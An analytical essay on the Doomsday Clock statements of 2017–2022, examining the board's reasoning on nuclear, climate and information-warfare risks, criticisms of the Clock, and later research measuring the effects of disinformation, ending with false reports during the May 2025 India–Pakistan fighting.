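# The Doomsday Clock statements of 2017–2022 on information warfare and emerging technology

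## How the Clock is set, and why it moved or stayed from 2017 to 2022

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for humanity destroying itself. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago that covers nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. *At doom's doorstep* (2022), a Bulletin press release, lists the founders as Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Eugene Rabinowitch and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs. They started the Bulletin in 1945, and two years later the painter Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for its first magazine cover. According to CNN (2018), she considered a letter U, for uranium, before choosing a clock that read seven minutes to midnight.

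For decades Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, set the Clock after talking to advisers. When he died in 1973 the job passed to the Bulletin's board, as the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. The present Science and Security Board dates from 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two, according to the Bulletin's page on the *Science and Security Board*. Nuclear weapons were the only concern at first. The board began to consider climate change in 2007, Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* (2018) reported, and by 2017 the Bulletin's standing description of the Clock also covered "new technologies emerging in other domains".

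The board meets in June and November and announces the time in January. It first consults a Board of Sponsors, which included 15 Nobel laureates according to the Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), 13 according to *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) and 11 according to the *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022). The 2017 document lists 15 members of the board itself, most of them specialists in nuclear policy, physics or climate. Herb Lin of Stanford University was the only specialist in cyber policy, and no member's biography mentioned AI.

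John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, then combines the members' contributions into a single text. Bronson thanked him in *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) for letting the experts "speak with one voice", and in *A new abnormal* (2019) for blending their differences, which she called "no easy feat". The published statements include no vote counts or dissents, so readers cannot tell how close any decision was. The 2020 heading below comes from the *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020).

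| Date | Title | Time to midnight | Main reason the board gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2017 | It is two and a half minutes to midnight | 2 min 30 s (30 s closer) | Little progress on nuclear and climate dangers; Donald Trump's words; Russian interference in the US election |
| 25 January 2018 | It is 2 minutes to midnight | 2 min (30 s closer) | Nuclear risk, above all North Korea; breakdown of the international order |
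| 24 January 2019 | A new abnormal: It is still 2 minutes to midnight | 2 min (no move) | Nuclear and climate dangers persisted, and information warfare made them worse |
| 23 January 2020 | Closer than ever: It is 100 seconds to midnight | 100 s (20 s closer) | Leaders were dismantling the treaties and institutions that contain the dangers |
| 27 January 2021 | This is your COVID wake-up call: It is 100 seconds to midnight | 100 s (no move) | Failures exposed by the pandemic, offset by a change of US policy |
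| 20 January 2022 | At doom's doorstep: It is 100 seconds to midnight | 100 s (no move) | A "mixed threat environment", no safer than the year before |

### Two moves of 30 seconds

The Clock had stood at three minutes to midnight since 2015. In January 2017 the board moved it 30 seconds closer, the first time it had moved the hand by less than a minute. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices in 2016, the United States and Russia were modernising their arsenals without negotiating over them, and governments showed little willingness to cut emissions beyond what they had agreed in Paris in 2015.

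American politics seems to have been the deciding factor. The board wrote that one person's statements, especially those of someone not yet in office, had not historically influenced the setting. It then came close to making an exception for Trump, who had suggested that South Korea and Japan acquire nuclear weapons and had expressed disbelief in the consensus on climate change. The accompanying press release, *It is now two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), stated more bluntly that the board had acted in part on "the words of a single person". The board moved the hand only half a minute because Trump had been president for just a matter of days.

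The board treated Russian interference in the election as a separate factor. It judged that hacking and deception campaigns, apparently directed from Moscow, had made the world more dangerous than a year earlier by casting doubt on American democracy and Russian intentions. The board announced the new time directly after that passage.

A year later the nuclear danger took "center stage", in Bronson's words. North Korea had tested what experts judged to be a two-stage thermonuclear device, and then a missile with a range of over 8,000 kilometres. Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, were threatening each other. The United States and Russia accused each other of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had rid Europe of medium-range nuclear missiles. For the first time in many years, the two countries were holding no nuclear arms control negotiations.

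The board judged that this situation, climate change, and the use of information technology against democracies were together enough to justify a move on their own. It also cited a breakdown of the international order, which recent American actions had worsened because neither allies nor adversaries could reliably predict what Washington would do. The hand now stood where Rabinowitch had put it in 1953, after the first American and Soviet thermonuclear tests.

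### The "new abnormal"

In 2019 the board left the time unchanged and called the situation a "new abnormal". Bronson recalled that members had begun using the phrase as they prepared for their discussions the previous autumn. The board meant that the world had been in an extreme state for two years and was in danger of getting used to it. Bronson described a departure from the time when the United States sought to lead in building global agreements, and a moment in which "fact is becoming indistinguishable from fiction". She worried that this would embolden autocrats and lull citizens into political paralysis. In its own description, the board focused more on war, citing a shifting landscape of simmering disputes that it considered as worrisome as the most dangerous times of the Cold War.

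In 2018 the United States left the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme and announced that it would leave the INF Treaty. Carbon dioxide emissions were rising again after a plateau. But Trump and Kim had met in Singapore and stopped threatening each other, although North Korea had taken no lasting step to limit its weapons. The board kept the Clock's time unchanged but insisted that this was no sign of stability. It never explained why the loss of two major agreements did not warrant a move. One guess is that improved relations with North Korea offset the loss.

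### Why 100 seconds

The 2020 statement, which the Bulletin reprinted in its *Annual Report 2019*, contains the most explicit reasoning of the six. The board first judged that the threats were at least as dangerous as in the two previous years, which alone would have been an argument for leaving the Clock at two minutes. It moved the Clock because it also found that the means by which leaders had managed these dangers were "being dismantled or undermined", and that nobody was making a realistic effort to replace them.

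So the board considered both the size of the dangers and the world's capacity to contain them. That capacity can shrink even if the dangers stay the same size. If two countries keep the same number of warheads but give up limits, inspections and talks, each knows less about what the other is building and has fewer ways to stop an arms race or a misunderstanding.

Events in 2019 fitted this pattern. The INF Treaty formally ended, and the United States and Russia began to compete in the missiles it had banned. The United States suggested it would not extend New START, which limits both countries' deployed strategic weapons, and might leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory to check on military activity. Iran, under renewed American sanctions, was enriching more uranium. On climate, the United States formalised its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement,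 and the UN conference in Madrid ended in what the board called "little more than a weak nudge".

The Bulletin explained in its press release *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020) that it switched from minutes to seconds to stress the need for action. Robert Rosner, the board's chair, linked the decision to the previous year's phrase. "We have indeed normalized a very dangerous world," he told Inverse (2020).

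### Two years without a move

The 2021 statement opened with COVID-19, which had killed 1.7 million people in 2020. The board argued that governments had ignored scientific advice and failed to cooperate in a plainly visible emergency, which made it hard to believe that they would do better with nuclear weapons or climate change. It said the pandemic itself was not an existential threat.

In January 2021 the board wrote that recent events "might justify moving the clock closer to midnight". Nuclear programmes were accelerating, countries planned to produce more fossil fuels, and false claims of a stolen election had led to the attack on the US Capitol three weeks earlier. The board weighed these against the election of Joe Biden, the announcement that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement, and Biden's offer to extend New START by five years. It judged that these developments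 had not yet produced enough progress to move the hand back, but were enough to keep it from moving forward.

By January 2022 some of the promises had become policy. The United States and Russia had extended New START and begun talks on nuclear stability, and the United States had rejoined the Paris Agreement. But China was building silos for long-range missiles on a large scale, and three powers were developing hypersonic missiles, which leave a target country little time to respond. Talks to revive the Iran deal had not succeeded. China and India had accepted net-zero emissions as a goal, but only for 2060 and 2070 respectively. Poorer countries remained largely unvaccinated. The statement also had a separate section on biological threats, which cited a US finding that Russia and North Korea had active biological weapons programmes.

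In January 2022, the board found the world "no safer than it was last year" and left the Clock unchanged. It said the "new abnormal" had persisted. It also called Ukraine a potential flashpoint and noted the Russian troops on its border, five weeks before Russia invaded.

### How much information warfare and technology counted

The Clock shows a single time, so how much each danger contributed has to be inferred from the wording of the statements. Deception campaigns affected the setting most directly in 2017, when the board cited Russian interference as one of its reasons for moving the Clock. In 2018 they came third, behind nuclear weapons and climate change, and the board based its decision mainly on nuclear risk and diplomatic disorder. The 2019 statement moved information warfare up to its opening lines and described the blurring of fact and fiction as part of the "new abnormal", but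 the board left the Clock unchanged.

In 2020 the board called information warfare a "threat multiplier", but its justification for moving the Clock 20 seconds was about treaties and institutions, and cited disinformation as part of the reason governments were failing. Disinformation was one of three areas of bad news that might have justified a move in 2021, and in 2022 the board wrote that it had made all the other trends worse. The subject became more prominent over these years, but its demonstrable effect on the Clock's time did not grow as much.

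Other new technologies mattered less. The board warned about AI, synthetic biology and cyber sabotage, but it did not give them as the deciding reason in any of the three years when it moved the Clock.

### Criticisms of the Clock, and the replies

Many critics deny that the Clock measures anything. UnHerd published the complaint that people tout the settings as objective when they are "anything but". Bronson conceded part of this to The Walrus, saying that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. The board publishes no formula and attaches no probability to a setting, so the 20-second move in 2020 doesn't represent any stated amount of risk. At best, the times rank the years from better to worse in the opinion of informed people.

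Even a ranking needs a consistent standard for what counts as evidence. The board took three positions that are each defensible but don't follow the same rule. In 2017 it moved the hand partly because of what Trump had said. In 2021 it treated Biden's announcements as a reason not to move the hand. Then, in the 2022 press release, Scott Sagan, a political scientist on the board, said the Clock is set not by good intentions "but by evidence of action".

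The charge of political bias predates the Trump presidency. Hot Air's *Retire the doomsday clock* (2016) argued that the Clock is about scientists' wish for political power. A Spectator piece traced the Clock to left-wing politics, and The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* objected, after a later setting, that the Bulletin routinely casts the United States as the chief source of instability. The last point has some merit, since the board did single out American conduct in 2018. The year before, it had described its approach as a broad, international view of long-term trends.

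The Clock's record does not fit a partisan bias well. In 2015, under Barack Obama, the board moved the Clock two minutes closer to midnight, more than the 80 seconds it moved during Trump's first term. After a year of Biden, the board left the Clock the closest to midnight it had ever been. The Clock was furthest from midnight, at 17 minutes, in 1991, under a Republican president. The board does firmly believe in treaties, international institutions and expert advice, and a reader who doubts their value will see less danger in their decline.

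Others object to the alarm itself. The American Council on Science and Health's *Doomsday Watchers Gleeful that It's Two Minutes to Apocalypse* argued that midnight is only minutes away however good things get, and that fear brings in money. According to UChicago News (2022), the Bulletin has always said it wants to spur people to action, not frighten them. That is hard to reconcile with Rabinowitch's stated purpose, quoted in Salon (2023): "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality."

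In the annual report, Jerry Brown, the former governor of California who chaired the Bulletin, responded to the charge that the Clock was a "gimmick". He asked how else anyone could communicate the seriousness of the moment to politicians, billionaires and media owners who "carry on as if nothing is wrong". He added that even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the experts were right would make the moment dangerous. His argument works as a defence of an alarm, and the 2020 announcement did draw nearly 7,000 print and broadcast stories in a week. But the same one-in-a-hundred chance would justify a warning in almost any year since 1947, so the argument does not support the Clock as a measure.

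The board itself made the boldest claim when it said in 2020 that the world was in more danger than at the height of the Cold War. It anticipated the objection that the superpowers had held tens of thousands more nuclear weapons then, and admitted that its claim "demands serious explanation". Its explanation was that arms control had decayed. That supports a comparison with 2018 well enough, but not one with 1953, when there was no system of nuclear treaties to decay. The board had itself described those early decades as "unregulated" in 2019. Climate change would have been the better argument, because it adds a second danger that nobody was counting in 1953. But including it means that the two settings measure different things, so the Clock could be closer to midnight in 2020 even if nuclear war had become less likely.

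## The argument that information warfare multiplies other dangers

The board mainly argued that disinformation does harm indirectly, because a society that cannot agree on facts will handle nuclear weapons and climate change worse than one that can. It did not use the term "threat multiplier" until the fourth of the six statements, and by then it had also changed its account of who was lying.

### How the wording changed

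In its 2017 statement, the Bulletin's board wrote that fake news, hacked emails and "information monocultures" may have had an illegitimate effect on the US presidential election. Democracy depends on an informed electorate, and voters help to choose policies on nuclear weapons and climate change. The board added that similar attacks elsewhere could undermine belief in representative government, "thereby endangering humanity as a whole". The board left out several steps in this argument and didn't supply them until 2019.

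By 2018 the concern of the Bulletin's board had grown from one election to trust in general. In that year's statement the board described a loss of trust in political institutions, the media, science and "in facts themselves", and held the abuse of information technology partly responsible. Lost trust is harder to fix than a false belief, because a voter who trusts no source will not accept a correction from any of them. The board also blamed companies for the first time, saying that established media outlets, Facebook and Google had been slow to protect people from manipulation.

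In the Bulletin's 2019 statement, the board wrote of "the intentional corruption of the information ecosystem". It said that nationalist leaders and their surrogates were lying shamelessly and calling the truth "fake news", and it counted "subnational groups of many stripes" among the offenders. The Russian campaign of 2016 had been an operation by one state against another, but the board was now also describing politicians who misled their own citizens.

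In *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that humanity faced two existential dangers and that cyber-enabled information warfare was a "threat multiplier" that undercut society's ability to respond to them. The board also warned for the first time about deepfakes, recordings it described as "essentially undetectable as false", which it expected to confuse both decision makers and citizens.

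The board used the pandemic as an example in the Bulletin's January 2021 statement. The World Health Organization had called the flood of true and false claims about COVID-19 an "infodemic". The board cited false cures, denials that the disease was serious and the politicisation of face masks, and concluded that "online lying literally killed". In the 2022 statement, it blamed a "corrupted information ecosphere" for undermining rational decisions. The same phrase appears near the top of the press announcement (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The board's main example was now the false belief that Biden had lost the 2020 election, which some members of Congress and many state leaders were spreading.

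### The causal chain

The board set out its reasoning most fully in 2019, and the other writings of Herbert Lin, its specialist in cyber policy, fill in much of the detail. The argument starts with how cheaply people can be reached online. *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations* (2017), by Lin and Jaclyn Kerr, then a research fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, defines such operations as the deliberate use of information to confuse or mislead an adversary, and perhaps to influence its choices. The paper lists what the internet changed: it connects very many people, delivers messages almost at once, hides the sender, works across distance and borders, and lets anyone publish for almost nothing. A government that wanted to address foreign voters in 1970 might have needed a radio station, and listeners could often guess whose it was, whereas today it can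 pose as a neighbour. The board added targeting to this list, since one campaign can reach a whole population and still tailor its political messages to narrow groups.

The next step depends on human psychology, which Lin explained to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2021, in testimony reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021). People have limited mental capacity, so under time pressure they take the first satisfactory answer, which may not be the best. They rely mostly on fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and much less on slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. They also want to keep the beliefs that hold their group together, and will reject true information that threatens those beliefs. Lin stressed that this applies to everyone, whatever their education or politics.

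Lin argues that technology companies unintentionally make the problem worse. Most large platforms depend on advertising, so they need to keep users there as long as possible, and content that appeals to System 1 does this. Any drift towards political extremes is a side effect of this business model, so not every step in the chain requires a hostile government.

Information warfare leads to the loss of agreed facts. Societies have usually left factual disputes to institutions such as courts, universities, newspapers and government agencies, and the board observed that these were under attack "precisely because they have provided stability". When people no longer accept any common authority on facts, they argue about whether a problem exists instead of how to deal with it.

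In a 2020 sentence about deepfakes, the board distinguished two ways that falsehoods could lead to disaster. They could cause misunderstandings or provocations that lead to war, or they could confuse the public so much that nobody acts on serious problems. The first can work much faster than the second. To block a climate law, a campaign has to mislead or divide a large number of people over years. The damage lasts because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that later action cannot undo the delay. In a nuclear crisis, a lie could be disastrous if it fooled only a handful of people at the wrong moment. The board wrote in 2021 that this could lead to a civilisation-ending war, though it did not describe how.

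The 2022 statement contains two further links. The board argued that the stolen-election story threatened American democracy, and with it the ability of the United States to lead the world in managing existential risk. The board assumed, without arguing for it, that the world needs American leadership. The other link is in the section on nuclear weapons. The rioters at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 came close to capturing Vice President Mike Pence and the "nuclear football" that travels with him, a backup system for launch commands. They might not have been able to use it. Still, this connects an online falsehood to nuclear weapons more concretely than most of the links the board offered, though the board didn't present it as an example of information warfare multiplying other dangers.

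### The minister's tweet

The six statements contain one specific case of a false story that provoked a nuclear threat. In her foreword to the Bulletin's 2017 statement, Rachel Bronson wrote that Pakistan's foreign minister had flexed the country's "nuclear muscle" in a tweet responding to a fabricated story about Israel. The incident was real, but Khawaja Muhammad Asif was the defence minister, not the foreign minister, as The Express Tribune reported in *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* (2016).

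The story appeared on the website AWD News. According to its headline, Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted that the first paragraph contradicted the headline by attributing the threat to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. On 23 December 2016 Asif answered on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Ynet's *Fake news story sets off Israel-Pakistan Twitter feud* reported that Israel's Defence Ministry called the story "totally fictitious" in a tweet the next day. Asif deleted his tweet, according to NTI, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* reported that Pakistani officials complained he had relied on fake news and consulted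 nobody.

The case fits the first half of the causal chain well. A senior official of a nuclear-armed state believed a fringe website's story, which a second look would have made doubtful. If anything, the correction strengthens Bronson's point, because a nuclear threat sounds more serious when it comes from the minister responsible for the armed forces.

The second half of the chain did not occur in this case. The denial appeared in the same medium as the threat within a day, and Asif's own colleagues criticized him. NTI raised the possibility of a similar incident during a diplomatic crisis, which is the case on which the board's argument depends. In a crisis, officials would have less time to check a report and more reason to fear the worst, but they would also have more people checking. The tweet doesn't show which of these would matter more. A story like this can also appear without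 information warfare, since a website can invent a nuclear threat just to attract clicks.

### A multiplier, or a threat of its own

Lin went further than the board. He had already warned of "the end of the Enlightenment" in the abstract of a 2017 seminar, which *Cyber-enabled Information Warfare in Canberra* (2017) reproduces. In a June article for the Bulletin, Lin (2019) argued that the corruption of the information ecosystem was "not just a multiplier" of nuclear and climate danger but had become "an existential threat in its own right", because it could bring about a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government. Stanford's page about the article, *The Existential Threat From Cyber-enabled Information Warfare*, puts this slightly more strongly, as a "realistic possibility". GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* called Lin's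 argument "a startling claim".

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war in a given year is 1 percent. If information warfare is a multiplier, it might raise this chance by half, to 1.5 percent. If it is instead an independent threat with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, the total chance of catastrophe is also about 1.5 percent. The two totals differ only when the underlying chance of nuclear war changes.

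| Invented yearly risk of nuclear war | Total risk if information warfare multiplies it by 1.5 | Total risk if information warfare adds 0.5 percent of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.5 percent | about 1.5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 0.75 percent | about 1 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 percent |

If the multiplier view is right, arms control also reduces the harm that disinformation can do. In Lin's view, disinformation would still be a problem in a world without nuclear weapons. Climate change fits the illustration less well, because warming is a harm that accumulates rather than an event that may or may not happen in a given year. Disinformation multiplies that harm mainly by delaying action.

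The board did not adopt Lin's thesis. Seven months after his article, with Lin still a member, it chose the word "multiplier" and continued to count two existential dangers. In 2021 it wrote that the dysfunction of the information ecosystem was a threat multiplier "at the very least", which allows for Lin's view but does not endorse it.

### Old propaganda, new quantity

The board knew that governments have always lied, but it argued in 2019 that "a quantitative change of sufficient magnitude qualifies as a qualitative change", and that the volume and speed of information had grown by orders of magnitude. The principle holds only in some cases. Extra cars, for example, barely slow a road until it is nearly full, and then a few more can bring it to a standstill. The board's argument works only if something in public debate has a similar capacity limit.

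American free speech law rests on the idea of a marketplace in which good ideas push out bad ones. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, provided there is time for discussion. In his testimony in the Bulletin, Lin argued that people now receive so much information, so quickly, that they can process only a small fraction of it. If he is right, more speech can correct falsehood only up to a limit, and the internet has exceeded that limit, which would be a change in kind.

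But the internet also makes corrections easy to publish, as the Israeli ministry showed, so the argument holds only if false stories spread better than true ones. Lin cited a study of Twitter as evidence that they do. The history of arms control also raises a problem for the board's argument. The board credited American and Soviet leaders, and later Russian ones, with agreements that drastically cut the number of deployed weapons, yet these governments also used propaganda. The agreements relied on verification and consultation, and officials were apparently able to establish facts between themselves while their governments misled the public. Nuclear diplomacy may therefore depend less on a healthy information ecosystem than the board believed.

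The same goes for nuclear decisions in a crisis, which voters do not make. The board acknowledged this when it urged Biden, in both 2021 and 2022, to give up the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. An informed electorate can influence budgets, treaties and the choice of president, so the 2017 argument about voters applies much better to slow dangers than to fast ones.

Even for slow dangers, agreement on facts is not enough. The board wrote in 2019 that countries which strongly supported cutting emissions were still doing too little. Those governments accepted the science, so lies cannot explain much of their failure, though cost and self-interest probably can. In 2018 the board also reported that American states, cities and businesses representing more than 40 percent of the population had reaffirmed their climate commitments despite what it called a sophisticated disinformation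 campaign. It blamed lies for deaths in the pandemic, but also blamed incomplete scientific knowledge, officials who contradicted each other, and shortages of protective equipment and hospital beds. This evidence is consistent with a multiplier but suggests that it could be fairly small. The board never estimated its size.

### In what sense existential?

Lin's stronger thesis depends on what "existential" means. The board's 2017 definition covers dangers to "the whole of humanity or to modern civilization as we know it". An information dystopia could endanger modern civilization but hardly the whole of humanity. The board pointed out in 2019 that nuclear war and climate change threaten the physical systems that supply food and energy. A collapse of democratic reasoning would leave those systems intact, at least at first, and most people in history have lived without democratic self-government.

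Lin used narrower wording in 2021, when he told Congress that perpetual civil war and extremism in the information sphere were an existential threat "to American civilization and democracy". Losing these would be terrible, but it would not end humanity. *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in ‘brain space'*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford centre where he works, reports that he had also said cyber weapons threaten advanced users of information technology more than less developed nations. The article gives North Korea as an example of a country with little internet infrastructure or tight control over expression, but no country would be so well placed in a global nuclear war.

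The board did not call COVID-19 an existential threat because the disease would not obliterate civilisation, and most versions of Lin's dystopia would also fail that stricter test. Lin's best defence may be that the damage could be permanent, because a civilisation that can no longer tell true from false cannot notice this failure or its other mistakes. But one of those other mistakes, such as a war or runaway emissions, would then probably destroy it. Information warfare would have acted as a multiplier, so the board's more modest claim is easier to defend.

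### The proposed remedies

From 2018 to 2020 the board asked for international rules. In 2018 it wanted protocols to "discourage and penalize" the use of information technology to undermine trust in institutions, science and objective reality. In 2019 it called for multilateral talks on domestic and international norms of behaviour. In 2020 it wanted the norms to penalise "the misuse of science", which it did not define, and asked only for "focused attention" to information technology. From 2021 it no longer called for penalties, and instead wanted governments, technology companies, academics and the media to cooperate in finding "practical and ethical ways" to combat false information.

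The board never explained who would impose the penalties or what would count as an offence. This became a bigger problem as its list of culprits grew to include presidents who lied to their own citizens. Such lies are not acts against another state, as hacking a foreign party's emails is, and presidents would be among those negotiating the rules. Lin doubted that "naming and shaming" would work on many governments. He also warned Congress that measures against Russian campaigns would inevitably affect Americans, whom the First Amendment protects. As an example, he said that Russian media and Rush Limbaugh's American radio show had both spread the unsupported claim that left-wing Antifa activists provoked the attack on the Capitol. Lin and Kerr concluded that free societies have no good large-scale solution.

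The board also asked citizens to use the internet to "insist on facts, and discount nonsense". This is hard to reconcile with its diagnosis, because if everyone is prone to fast thinking and group loyalty, people will often fail to notice that they have been fooled. Someone who believes that the 2020 election was stolen, for example, also thinks he is insisting on facts. Lin had made the related criticism that the platforms' early measures, such as Facebook's system for flagging questionable news sites, mostly required users to do extra mental work.

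In 2022 the board complained that the companies' behaviour had "changed hardly at all", yet it still asked only for their cooperation and proposed nothing about the advertising model that Lin had described. Lin's advice to Congress was modest compared with his thesis. He said the Pentagon could not protect the whole country from information warfare but was well placed to protect the armed forces and their families.

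## How the claims about information warfare have held up

The board gave examples of disinformation doing harm but few measurements. Researchers have since measured several of the steps by which the board said disinformation leads to harm. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other while many false reports circulated.

### Russian accounts and American votes

In 2017 the board suggested that fake news and hacked emails might have had an illegitimate effect on the US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested part of that idea in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The agency, closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly between April 2016 and the election, and matched their answers to the posts in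 each person's timeline.

The researchers estimated that at least 32 million American users could have seen a post from the Russian campaign, but most saw very few. One percent of the sample accounted for 70 percent of all exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mainly reached people who already favoured Trump.

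Eady and colleagues then found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, on how far apart the candidates were, or on whom to vote for. Their best estimate for the vote was a drop of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 percent interval running from a drop of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a rise of 0.78 points among them would have shifted the whole vote by less than 0.2 points, compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

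The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the tweets had no effect, and it does not cover other platforms or the hacked emails. Eady and colleagues also point out that a foreign campaign can succeed by provoking a reaction in the country it targets. Years of argument over whether the 2016 result was legitimate may have damaged trust even if the tweets changed no votes. In that case, the alarm about Russian interference, including the board's, would have helped the Russian campaign.

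### How much falsehood people see

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, published in Nature, and concluded that public debate overstates the problem. For example, Russian troll content reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Around the 2016 election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites. Fake news sites account for about 0.1 percent of the American media diet when television is included. But Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

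Herbert Lin's view is that platforms push users towards extremes, but in their review Budak and colleagues read the recent evidence as showing that algorithms on average push users towards more moderate content, and offer extreme material mostly to people who have looked for it. In testimony reprinted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lin cited a Twitter study which found that false news spread faster and more widely than true news. That finding is compatible with the review's, because false stories can spread faster than true ones and still be a small part of what people read.

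Other researchers think this picture is too comforting. Another Nature commentary of 2024, by Ullrich Ecker and co-authors, called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think, and Scientific American cited it in a report on the dispute. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025), Ecker, Tay and colleagues answered the two main opposing arguments, that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal influence on political or other behaviour. They argue that misinformation is far from negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied", and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour.

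Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as misinformation. Most of the low figures are based on lists of untrustworthy websites, which miss false claims that a president makes in a speech and ordinary news channels broadcast. Low traffic to fake news sites is therefore a poor measure of exposure to the stolen-election story, the board's main example in 2022. Low average exposure also does not rule out serious harm, since the crowd that attacked the Capitol was a tiny share of the electorate. Budak and colleagues accept this point and want to hold platforms accountable for the small groups that consume the most false and extreme material. They also warn that the harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where data are scarce.

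### Vaccines as a test of collective action

The board's claim that lies about COVID-19 led to deaths is easier to test than its claims about climate policy, because researchers can show people a message and ask whether they would still accept a vaccine. Sahil Loomba and co-authors did this in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that they showed 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States misinformation recently circulated on social media, and gave another 1,000 in each country factual information as a control. Beforehand, 54.1 percent of the British and 42.5 percent of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After they saw the misinformation, these shares fell by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points.

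The experiment shows that false claims can change what people intend to do, but not how often this happens, because everyone in the main group had to look at the posts. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said it could not reproduce a real platform. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, reviewed this and similar experiments and concluded that the average effect on intentions is small.

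In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured persuasion and reach separately, reasoning that a message has a large impact only if it both persuades and reaches many people. They tested how headlines affected willingness to be vaccinated in experiments with 18,725 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used the results for 130 stories to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They then weighted each link by its number of views.

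Facebook links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to vaccinate more per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged falsehoods lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, and unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a vaccination. The death was real, and the article said the cause was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. The story drew 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together.

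These numbers support the board's concern about the information ecosystem more than its concern about information warfare, which requires an intent to deceive. A newspaper looking for readers did more harm than people who set out to mislead. The harm from deliberate deception was still not trivial. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so a drop of 0.05 points corresponds to more than 100,000 people, some of whom may have died for lack of a vaccine. The estimate is rough because it concerns intentions and relies on predictions for the great majority of links.

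Vaccination is also easier to influence with false claims than climate policy is, because a person can refuse a vaccine immediately and on their own. None of these studies examined whether false claims influenced a legislature.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India launched missile strikes on Pakistani territory. Pakistan retaliated, and the two sides fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. The conflict was a much harder test of the board's argument than the Pakistani defence minister's tweet of 2016, because this time the lies circulated during the fighting.

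Indian users of X claimed that the port of Karachi had been destroyed. One such post received two million views, and another user illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the London-based research group ISD, found at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port based on such posts. The port's own account then announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port blamed hackers for the announcement. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, some channels also said that Indian troops had invaded Islamabad.

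*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) also documents invented reports of a coup in Pakistan and describes how an Indian minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared an old picture of a naval exercise as proof of the Karachi attack. Pakistani users passed off old crash footage as Indian losses and spread a story that Indian soldiers had raised a white flag. An official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III, and the montage received 2.4 million views.

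Some of this was deliberate. One Indian account told its more than 460,000 followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." But those involved were often influencers and television channels with no proven orders from a government, so the board's description of states attacking each other's public only partly fits them.

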